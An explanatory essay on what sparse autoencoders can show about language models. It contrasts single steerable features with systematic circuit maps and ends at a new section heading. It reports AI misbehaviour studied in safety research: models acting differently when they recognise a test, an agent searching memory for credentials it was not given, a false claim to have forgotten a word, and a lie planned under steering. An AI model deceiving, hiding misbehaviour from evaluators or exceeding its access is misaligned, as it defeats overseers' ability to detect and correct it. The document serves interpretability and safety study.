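# Limits of sparse autoencoder analysis: isolated findings and systematic maps of model computation

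## What a sparse autoencoder extracts from a language model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into pieces a person can label. Each piece is one unit of the small network and is usually called a feature. A feature may seem to stand for a city, a bug in a program, or deception. The deception features drew the interest of people who work on AI safety, because if deception left a recognizable trace inside a model, one could watch for it or try to suppress it. A feature with a convincing label is evidence that something exists in the model, but it doesn't show whether other features are involved in the same behaviour or how any of them produce it. Much of this difficulty comes from what the autoencoder computes.

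### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. It then converts the list at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A researcher with access to the model can copy out the list for any token at any layer. This list is called an activation, and it is a vector, or a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries.

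A layer reads the current values in the list, computes something from them and adds the result to them. The running sum is called the residual stream. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that it holds the accumulated contributions of all the earlier layers. This makes it a natural place to attach an autoencoder. One can also attach an autoencoder to the output of a single component, such as the block of neurons (the MLP) inside a layer, and then the features describe what that component adds.

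Language model activations can be hard to interpret one number at a time. Inside an MLP, each number is the output of one neuron. Individual neurons in some image models match recognisable things, such as curves, but this seems to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and an observer who sees it fire learns very little about which of its triggers is present.

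The individual entries of the residual stream are no easier to interpret, because the architecture gives them no special status, at least to a first approximation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the model's input. If we apply an invertible linear transformation to every embedding and build its inverse into the weights that follow, the model behaves exactly as before, but every entry means something different. So to find any concepts there, we have to look along directions that may combine all the entries.

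### The superposition hypothesis

The search for such directions rests on two assumptions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction, and the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand perpendicular directions, so a model with that many dimensions could represent only a thousand cleanly separate concepts. The superposition hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular.

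Concepts interfere with one another when their directions overlap. When one concept is present, the activation also extends slightly along the directions of others, as if they were faintly present too. Elhage and colleagues argue that a network can tolerate this interference when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Sparse concepts rarely occur together, and a nonlinear step can remove the faint false signals that remain.

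To test the idea, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress synthetic inputs into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When the inputs were dense, the networks kept only the most important inputs, as many as there were dimensions. When the inputs were sparse and the network had a nonlinear output, it stored more inputs than it had dimensions, in overlapping directions. This shows that superposition can happen in a trained network, but it is still disputed whether it is a good account of large language models. Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how far their toy results generalise.

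Polysemantic neurons are not by themselves proof of superposition either. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model has a single neuron that is either on or off. The model sees four equally common contexts, A to D, which never overlap and are each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must guess among three tokens in the other contexts, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the model has no superposition.

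If the hypothesis is right, reading activations means finding a set of directions such that a few of them, in the right amounts, add up to each activation. Mathematicians call this problem sparse dictionary learning and have studied it since the 1990s. There are more unknown amounts than there are numbers in the activation, so the problem can be solved only by requiring most of the amounts to be zero. Even with that requirement, solving it exactly is computationally intractable in general.

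The sparse autoencoder approximates it with less compute. After some interim reports by other groups, two papers established the method for language models in the autumn of 2023. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September, and Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October. Besides saving compute, Bricken and colleagues wanted to avoid finding structure that the model cannot use, which a more powerful algorithm might do. An autoencoder resembles the model's own MLP layers, so it should be about as able as they are to separate features.

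### Encoder, decoder and loss

Write **x** for an activation with *D* entries. The autoencoder has *F* features, where *F* is usually much larger than *D*. (The whole set is the dictionary.) Feature *i* comes with a list of encoder weights **w**ᵢ, which serves to detect it, and a decoder direction **d**ᵢ, which serves to rebuild the activation from it. Both have *D* entries. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is active:

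$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

The dot product **w**ᵢ · **x** multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when **x** points the same way as **w**ᵢ. The bias *b*ᵢ is a single learned number that raises or lowers the bar. ReLU leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active features, each in proportion to its strength, together with a fixed offset **b**:

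$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The result **x̂** is the reconstruction, and the part it misses, **x** − **x̂**, is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible. The form is that of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\right]$$

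Here 𝔼 stands for the average over the activations in the training set, and the double bars for the length of a vector. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with feature activity at a rate λ that the researcher picks in advance. Without the factor ‖**d**ᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged by making every *f*ᵢ tiny and every **d**ᵢ correspondingly long.

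Raising λ, the weight on the sparsity penalty, leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that with no penalty, the network could copy its input faithfully without separating it into features. Newer designs mostly keep the encoder and decoder but change the rule for which features can be active. For example, TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the *K* strongest features for each activation, while JumpReLU learns a threshold that a feature must exceed.

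The language model stays frozen while the autoencoder trains, and the training uses no labels. The loss also has no term for the model's output. An autoencoder could therefore learn regularities of the text that are present in the activations but don't affect the output, and ruling this out takes further experiments. The loss doesn't reward a match with human concepts either, though researchers hope that sparsity will produce one.

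Researchers usually report three figures for a trained autoencoder. The average number of active features per token, often written L0, measures sparsity. Variance explained measures fidelity. It is one minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the average squared distance of activations from their mean, so a perfect reconstruction scores 100% and an autoencoder that always returned the mean activation would score zero. The third figure is how many features are dead, meaning that they never fire over some large sample, which Templeton and colleagues set at ten million tokens. Dead features count toward the dictionary's nominal size but describe nothing, so that size can greatly overstate the number of working features. None of these figures measures whether the features mean anything. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working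 and found nothing satisfactory, so they used a mixture of such statistics and inspection by eye.

### Three concepts in a plane

The smallest case of superposition has three concepts, A, B and C, in two dimensions. Give each a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

$$\mathbf{d}_A = (1,\,0) \qquad \mathbf{d}_B = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right) \qquad \mathbf{d}_C = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

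This triangle is also the best arrangement that Elhage and colleagues found for three equally important and equally sparse features. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −½ with each of the other two. We can build an autoencoder by hand, with encoder weights equal to these directions and no biases.

If A is present at strength 2 and the others are absent, the activation is (2, 0). The three dot products are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative values are interference, and ReLU sets them to zero. The encoder therefore outputs 2, 0, 0, which are the correct strengths, and the decoder rebuilds the activation without error.

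When A and B are both at strength 2, each lowers the other's reading by 1, so the encoder outputs 1, 1, 0. It identifies the right concepts but at half their strength, and the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. When all three concepts are at strength 2, their directions cancel.

| Concepts present, at strength 2 | Activation | Encoder reading (A, B, C) | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
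| A | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| A and B | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

Doubling the encoder weights corrects the reading for the pair to 2, 2, 0 but changes the reading for A alone to an incorrect 4, 0, 0. A search over feature amounts specific to the pair's activation would find 2, 2, 0, which rebuilds the activation perfectly with fewer features than any other exact solution. The original encoder misses this solution because it applies the same single multiplication to every activation. Lamsiyah and colleagues list this gap between a shared encoder and a fresh search for each input as one of several separate reasons an autoencoder can fail to recover the features that are present.

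The bottom row is worse, since no method could recover three concepts from an activation of zero, yet the reconstruction is perfect. The same thing happens less visibly when A has strength 3 and B and C each have strength 1. Their sum is again (2, 0), so the encoder outputs 2, 0, 0 and misses B and C, but the reconstruction error is still zero.

The encoder can therefore recover the concepts only if the data is sparse, meaning that the concepts rarely occur together. Suppose each of the three is present independently on one token in a hundred. Of the tokens with at least one, only about 1% have more than one, and the encoder is right on the other 99%. If each is present on half the tokens, the share with more than one rises to 57%.

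The penalty determines which of the possible decompositions is chosen. An activation of (2, 0) has infinitely many exact decompositions, including feature strengths of 2, 0, 0, of 3, 1, 1 and of 5, 3, 3. The penalty adds 2λ, 5λ and 11λ to their respective losses, so the loss is lowest for the one with a single active feature. This is the right choice when concepts are sparse, but not if the true strengths are 3, 1, 1. The penalty also makes the measured strengths too low. For A alone, the loss at strength *a* is (2 − *a*)² + λ*a*, which is smallest at *a* = 2 − λ/2. With λ at 0.4, this gives a strength of 1.8 instead of 2. This shrinkage is one reason newer designs select features in other ways.

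### How a feature gets its label

After training, a feature is a direction and a number, without a name. To name it, researchers run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature activates most strongly, and guess a label from what they have in common, such as "bridges" if they all mention bridges. Templeton and colleagues show passages from the top twenty, and also sample at random from bands of weaker activation, where a feature is often less clear-cut.

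Millions of features are too many to interpret by hand. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated the task for neurons. GPT-4 received passages along with a neuron's activity on them and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to predict the activity, and the score measured how well the prediction matched the actual activity. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to autoencoders. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic method, which is to show a language model some texts on which the feature is strong and some on which it is weak, and ask what the strong ones have in common. Another pass checks whether the texts that fit the description are the ones on which the feature fires.

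A label based on example passages is a hypothesis about the feature, and it is limited by the passages used. Templeton and colleagues displayed passages from public collections of web pages and other documents. These included none of the user-and-assistant dialogue used in their model's later training, so a feature that mainly concerned such dialogue might have looked obscure or misleading. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) aims to label features without example texts. Its method inserts a feature's direction into a language model and fine-tunes the layers above the insertion point to describe it. Most labels are still based on passages, which show only what activates a feature. A feature could respond reliably to bridges and have no effect on anything the model writes.

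### Steering, ablation and attribution

To find out what a feature does, researchers change it while the model runs. Steering, or clamping, forces feature *i* to a chosen value *c* and lets the later layers carry on from the altered activation:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \left(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

The formula edits the original activation, so the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct stays in place. If the experimenter replaced the activation with an edited reconstruction, both the edit and the loss of that part would change the output.

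Ablation is the same operation with *c* set to zero, usually at a single token. It measures how removing the feature changes the output, and it requires a separate run of the model for each active feature at each position.

Attribution is a faster way to estimate the effect of ablating each feature. It computes the gradient **g** of the difference between the logits of two candidate next tokens (how that difference responds to a tiny change in each entry of **x**) and gives feature *i* the score *f*ᵢ(**x**) × (**g** · **d**ᵢ). The same gradient works for every feature. The estimate assumes that the logit difference changes linearly as the feature's activation falls to zero, which later layers do not guarantee, so researchers often use attribution to shortlist features and then ablate those.

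## What a demonstration claims and what a systematic map claims

When researchers label a feature "deception" and show that steering it makes a model lie, they have learned something about one feature in the cases they tried. This result is easily mistaken for a finding about deception in the model as a whole. Three different claims are involved, and they need different evidence.

### Existence, coverage and mechanism

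The existence claim is that some feature *i* responds to a concept and affects a behaviour, in a set *T* of tested cases:

$$\exists\, i:\ \text{in the cases in } T,\ i \text{ responds to the concept, and changing } f_i \text{ changes the behaviour}$$

Templeton and colleagues make this kind of claim about a Golden Gate Bridge feature. They aim to show that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour. Both claims could be true even if the feature failed to activate on half of all references to the bridge.

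The coverage claim concerns a behaviour, a stated range *R* of inputs and a list *S* of model parts, which may be features or larger components:

$$\forall p:\ \ p \text{ affects the behaviour on some input in } R \ \Rightarrow\ p \in S$$

No real list is likely to satisfy this exactly, so a usable coverage claim includes a measurement of how much of the behaviour depends on parts outside *S*.

The mechanism claim is that the researchers know how the parts combine. They have a rule *g* that predicts what the model will do on an input *x* after an intervention *a*:

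$$\forall x \in R,\ \forall a \in A:\quad g(x,a) \approx b(x,a)$$

Here *b*(*x*, *a*) is what the model actually does, and *A* is a class of interventions. The class must include some interventions that the researchers did not use to work out *g*, since many different rules could fit the results they already had.

A demonstration claims that something exists, which one good example can prove. A systematic map makes claims about every part of the model's computation and about every input, so a single counterexample can refute them. Templeton and colleagues make clear that their work is a demonstration. They describe their set of features as incomplete and say they lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

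### A model with two routes to lying

Suppose a model can produce a lie by either of two internal routes. Route A is active when a user asks for a falsehood, such as a cover story. Route B is active when the model misreports its own work. Researchers have found a feature on route A and labelled it "deception", but nobody has found anything on route B.

| Active routes | Known feature | Output | Output after ablating the feature |
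|---|---|---|---|
| A only | fires | lie | truth |
| B only | silent | lie | lie |
| A and B | fires | lie | lie |
| neither | silent | truth | truth |

Researchers who want examples of lying will probably ask the model for them, so their test cases will come from the first and last rows. On those rows, the feature fires only when the model lies, ablating it makes the model answer truthfully, and steering it upwards on an honest answer produces a lie. The existence claim is true and well supported, but the feature never fires when the model misreports its own work.

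Cases like the third row can lead to a different error. Ablating the feature changes nothing in that row because route B produces the lie without it. A researcher who tested only such cases might conclude that the feature has no role in lying, although it belongs to a working route. Ablating one part at a time can therefore make a part look irrelevant when another part can produce the same output.

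### A million labelled features

A much longer list of features would not solve the problem by itself. If researchers had a million accurately labelled features from one layer but didn't know how later layers use them, they would have a million existence claims. The list might include a feature on route B, but they couldn't tell from its length whether it did. To find out, they would have to measure how much of the behaviour depends on things outside the list.

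Even a complete list of a layer's features would not show how later layers use them. Suppose that two features at this layer stand for "the user asks about a drug dose" and "the user is a child", and that the model refuses to answer when both are active. Later layers might require both features for a refusal in one model, but only one of them in another. The two models could have identical features and activations at this layer, and they would both refuse whenever the two features were active together. But if we ablated one of the features, the first model would answer and the second would still refuse, and we couldn't predict which would happen from the labels alone.

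### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The opposite case is an account that covers one narrow behaviour but includes the connections. The best-known early example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper measured performance as the right name's logit minus the other name's. This difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

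The parts in their account are attention heads, 12 to a layer, which move information between token positions. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced a head's activation along chosen paths with its activation on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and looked for large drops in the logit difference. This led them to a circuit of 26 heads, which carries out roughly the following procedure:

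1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from "John".
3. A last group, the name movers, copies the name that still receives attention, "Mary", to the output.

To test the account, they formulated three criteria. Let *M* be the full model, *C* the circuit, and *F* the average logit difference. They measured *F*(*C*) by knocking out every head outside the circuit, which means replacing each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that use three unrelated names. This keeps grammatical information but removes any trace of which name was repeated.

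Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| \ \text{ is small}$$

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. But a circuit can be faithful and still leave out a second route. If *C* contains only route A of a two-route model, it performs as well as the whole. Completeness therefore requires circuit and model to stay alike after the same damage to both:

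$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \ \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

If *K* is all of route A, removing it leaves nothing of the circuit, but the model still has route B and performs the task. The large difference between the two shows that the circuit left out route B.

Minimality requires every part *v* of the circuit to matter in some condition:

$$\forall v \in C\ \ \exists K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}:\ \ |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \ \text{ is large}$$

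The set *K* accounts for redundancy. When a circuit has both routes, removing one part of route A changes nothing unless we also remove route B.

GPT-2 small has spare heads of this kind. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

Completeness was the hardest criterion to meet. The 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small differences. But when they built up *K* one element at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. A simpler circuit without the backup heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, but even random sampling showed that it was less complete. A good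 faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence of coverage. On minimality, every part had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference.

The mechanism claim did better on a new prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name was repeated, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated "Mary", and the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the model processes them. On these inputs some heads also attend to the second "Mary", which the original account doesn't cover. That account was stated for 15 sentence templates, and the added sentence takes the inputs outside that range.

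### What later work found wrong

The 87% depends partly on how it is measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that Wang and colleagues specified the circuit by its connections but tested it by knocking out whole heads. A head's output reaches many later components, so knocking out the head and cutting one of its connections are different experiments. Researchers also choose what value replaces the original activation and at which token positions. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of choices. They conclude that a faithfulness score reflects these choices as well as the circuit.

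Faithfulness can mean how well a circuit performs the task or how closely it matches the model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, separates the two. In GPT-2 small, some heads make the right answer less likely, so leaving them out could improve the circuit's task performance while making it a worse description of the model.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) replaced the three criteria with strict statistical tests. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the model should each outperform the other on about half of the examples. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of what remains is still statistically related to the model's. The minimality test compares the effect of removing each connection with the effect of removing irrelevant connections added at random. The indirect-object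 circuit failed all three tests, while two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed all three. Of the other three circuits found in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed one and one passed none.

The circuit may still be real despite these failures. Shi and colleagues stress that the circuits they tested are far from random subnetworks, but this is a fairly easy standard to meet. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits outperforms all 100 random sets of connections of the same size. A circuit that contained only route A would probably do so too.

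Completeness is still difficult to establish. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes that many different circuits may reach the same faithfulness, and warns against treating circuits found by hand as the ground truth. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) and *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) avoid the search over subsets by removing the whole circuit and measuring how well the rest of the model performs the task. This would reveal that route B exists, but not where it is.

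Minimality has a similar problem with combinations. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a circuit may break if we remove any single component, yet still work if we remove several together. For example, if two heads cancel each other out, removing either one leaves the other's effect uncancelled, but removing both may do no harm.

Finally, Wang and colleagues did not try to explain the MLPs. Knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer left the model unable to perform the task, so their account omits something the behaviour depends on. The circuit is an attempt at a systematic map, with a stated range, tested predictions and a partial measurement of what it leaves out, but its coverage is incomplete even for one of the simplest things a small model does.

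### Presence and absence

An incomplete map can still be enough to show that a model has a problem. The argument has three premises:

1. "The model has a deceptive process" is an existence claim. It is true if there is at least one such process.
2. One verified case is enough to establish an existence claim.
3. A demonstration can supply such a case without a list of the model's other parts.

The third premise holds only if the case is one of deception. A deception feature might fire because the text is about lying, and a lie that appears only under steering shows that the model can be made to lie. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of such features, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. To establish that a model deceives, researchers would have to observe it deceiving without steering, and then check the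 behaviour itself.

An argument for absence needs more:

1. "The model has no deceptive process on the range *R*" is a claim about every process that could operate on those inputs.
2. A silent feature rules out only the processes that would have activated it.
3. Silence therefore supports absence only to the extent that the features being watched cover the possible processes.

The third step is where coverage comes in. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that a model has a deceptive process, and our check would detect one 60% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the check finds nothing, the chance falls to

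$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9} \approx 4\%$$

If the check would detect 95% of such processes, the chance falls to about 0.6%. So coverage doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, but we need an estimate of it. If we only have a demonstration that the feature works in some cases, we don't know whether coverage is 95% or 5%.

Templeton and colleagues hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety" that shows whether a model that appears safe in training will also be safe in deployment. A demonstration could be enough to fail a model, but passing one would mean claiming that unsafe behavior is absent on inputs nobody has seen yet, so the analysis would need to cover a range of inputs wide enough to include them.

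Other uses need only the first argument. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. In one of their examples, researchers want to know what makes news headlines attract readers. They use an autoencoder to find concepts that seem to predict engagement, then label the headlines for each concept directly and check whether the relationship holds. They no longer need the feature's activations then, so it matters little if the feature misses some headlines. The same approach could uncover an unknown bias in a language model, though it could not show that there were no others.

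### Whether a complete map is needed

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that safety work can do without a complete map. In the 2025 update in which their team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, they doubt that a model has one true set of concepts to find. They suggest that "a decent approximation" of its computation might be enough for several important goals, including detecting models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

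Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind developed this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering and proposed judging methods by whether they help with concrete tasks. Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it often recognized that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little else about what was happening inside the model.

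The example supports the pragmatic view, because the audit didn't need a list of everything relevant to find a problem that ordinary tests had missed. But the audit shows only that the problem was present, and 8% may not be its full extent. The figure is also somewhat uncertain, since the direction might contain concepts related to misalignment and so cause some of the behaviour. Nanda's team raise this possibility, though they don't think it happened here.

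Four days later Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer, whereas a proper debugger exposes wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know about. He also expects methods we understand to be more likely to keep working on future systems, or at least to give some warning before they fail.

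Gao's evidence of progress includes a direct comparison with the indirect-object circuit. That circuit used over two dozen whole heads, each with 64 channels, while his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their knockouts are also more demanding, because they replace values with averages over all of the pretraining text instead of over sentences from the task. But the team trained new models to have such simple circuits, so the result doesn't yet show that anyone can do the same for an existing model. Gao also concedes that every current technique scores zero on the strongest measures of understanding that researchers can think of.

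One reader commented that even a human with unlimited time could not answer questions about a model perfectly, because they would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidated the answer. This is the strictest form of the argument about absence, and it seems right about perfect answers. But a map could still support a claim of absence with some stated probability if researchers measured how much of the model it left unexplained.

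The pragmatic view also comes close to needing such a measurement. Nanda's team think that networks have some legible structure and a long tail of messy heuristics, and they accept strategies that "ignore/bound" the mess. Ignoring it may be reasonable when the aim is to find problems, but bounding it means measuring what the account leaves out, which is part of a coverage claim.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he wanted a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe. In the earlier calculation, a second check that also detected 60% of deceptive processes would reduce the 4% to about 2% if its failures were independent of the first check's. They might not be independent, because both checks could miss route B if both had been developed on lies that users asked for.

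## Deception and refusal features: what the experiments showed

The two-route model was only an illustration, but researchers have steered features labelled as deception, secrecy and honesty in real models. The first case was Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024. That May, Templeton and colleagues published three dictionaries for its middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They found features for secrecy, manipulation, power-seeking and dangerous content, and tested what some of them do.

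### Finding and steering the features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Nobody can read through 34 million features, so the researchers searched for relevant ones, mainly by giving the model a prompt about a concept and seeing which features fired most strongly on particular tokens. The strongest features often related to punctuation or single words, so the researchers also used sets of prompts and kept only the features that fired on all of them. They often added contrasting prompts and discarded any feature that fired on those. Claude models wrote some of the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. The researchers also looked at features whose directions were close to that of a feature they had already found, and ranked features by their attribution to a particular output.

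A search like this finds features that match a description the researchers already have in mind. It would probably miss a feature for a kind of deception that nobody thought to put in a prompt. The results also lean towards deception as a topic. Templeton and colleagues list ten features under "deception and social manipulation", and most of the labels describe things people do in stories and news reports, such as tricking others or misleading the public. Two of the ten have labels about expressing empathy and stating an opinion, which need not involve deception.

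One feature fires on text about secrecy and discretion, such as talk of "black ops". The researchers clamped it to five times the highest value it reached on the dictionary's training data and gave the model a scratchpad to think on before answering. There, the model wrote a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret.

A cruder method did not have this effect. The researchers took one or two prompts about secrecy and one or two without it, subtracted the average activations, and steered with the difference. They compared the two methods on seven concepts. Both worked for two concepts, but for the other five, including secrecy, only the feature steered the model usefully. So the dictionary had isolated something that contrasting a few prompts had not. The comparison was informal, though, and the researchers expect that a difference based on more examples might work as well as a feature or better.

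In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. The model falsely claimed that it had, although a transformer cannot forget a word on request. Among the features active just before this answer, they found one for internal conflict and dilemmas. When they clamped it to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer.

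The conflict feature was already active when the model gave the false answer, but strengthening it made the model answer truthfully. Inferring from this activity that the feature caused the falsehood would have gotten its effect backwards. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model was trying to mislead or just playing along with an odd request.

These experiments differ in what they show about the earlier distinction between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. The passages that activate the secrecy feature show that the model knows about secrecy. The scratchpad experiment shows that the model can plan a lie when someone forces the feature's activation up. The "forget" case is the only one in which the model said something untrue without steering. Templeton and colleagues add that such features are unsurprising, since the training text is full of stories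 of betrayal. They claim that many of the features seem plausibly useful for safety, but not that any has proved useful.

### From a steerable feature to a deception mechanism

It is tempting to draw a stronger conclusion from results like these:

1. The feature fires on deceptive text.
2. Forcing the feature to a high value makes the model deceive.
3. Therefore the feature is the model's deception mechanism, and we can catch or prevent deception by watching it or turning it down.

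The first premise is ambiguous because "deceptive text" can mean text about deception or text that deceives. A review of a spy novel can discuss deception without deceiving anyone, and a model can falsely report that it has run some tests without mentioning deception. Most labels come from web text and film dialogue, where text about deception is much easier to recognise than text that deceives.

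Templeton and colleagues found a security vulnerability feature that fires both on discussions of vulnerabilities and on code that contains one. This gives them some reason to hope that deception features will generalise in the same way, so that a dictionary trained on stories about lying might also respond when the model lies. But the support is limited, because a vulnerability is visible in the code, while a lie looks the same as an honest mistake unless we know what the speaker believes.

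The same ambiguity affects monitoring in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how researchers monitored features during training. They chose features for a list of concepts that included deception and unsafe behaviour, measured them on samples of the model's work, and flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. A Claude-based system then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers discarded the groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and reviewed the most worrying of the rest by hand. They used the features to find transcripts to review, but had to read those transcripts to decide whether the model had done anything wrong.

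Even a feature that fires during a real lie may contribute nothing to it. Templeton and colleagues ablated every active feature in two ordinary sentence completions and compared the effects with how strongly the features had fired. The correlation was only 0.12, while attribution scores correlated with the ablation effects at 0.81. Neither completion involved a lie, but the results show that a feature's strength can be a poor guide to its influence.

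The second premise depends on what "forcing" involves. Templeton and colleagues report that they typically had to push features outside their observed range to get interesting results. They also clamped each feature at every token, although a feature normally fires on only a few. They suspect that a single feature needs such a hard push because it usually acts together with several related ones. Suppose, for example, that the model plans a lie whenever the strengths of five related features add up to 5, and that none of the five exceeds 1 in normal text. Forcing one of them to 5 would then produce the lie on its own, even though that feature normally contributes only a fifth of the required total.

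A less favourable explanation is that an activation far outside the usual range may make later layers behave in ways they never would in normal operation. At around 100 times a feature's maximum, the model breaks down and may repeat a single token indefinitely. Five times is much milder, and the scratchpad text was coherent, but coherence doesn't show that the model would reach the same state by itself. When the researchers clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, the model alternated between racist text and condemning itself for writing it. They caution that this doesn't mean the model would say racist things in normal use, and the same caution applies to the planned lie.

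A feature's effect can also reverse as the push gets stronger. In one session, an early version of Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for credentials that nobody had given it, while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" fired. When Anthropic strengthened this feature, the model stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and declined to continue, although Anthropic had expected that the change might encourage the search. Pushing the feature below zero also reduced the search, but the model then continued the task by ordinary means. In some other cases, a moderate push increased the misbehaviour and a stronger one led to refusal.

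Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad. On this account, weak steering makes the action more salient, while strong steering triggers whatever makes the model refuse. In support, Anthropic notes that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative, with "hateful" and "disgusted" among the closest. This evidence is weak, because even the closest direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. The reversal itself is better established, and it means that steering at a single strength cannot settle what a feature does. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues had warned that a mismatch between when a feature fires and what it does could mislead them, though they had not yet seen a case of it.

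Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the model may also be able to lie without the feature. To show that deception depends on the feature, we would have to suppress the feature in many cases where the model lies without steering, and see whether the model tells the truth instead.

### Strategic lies in a game

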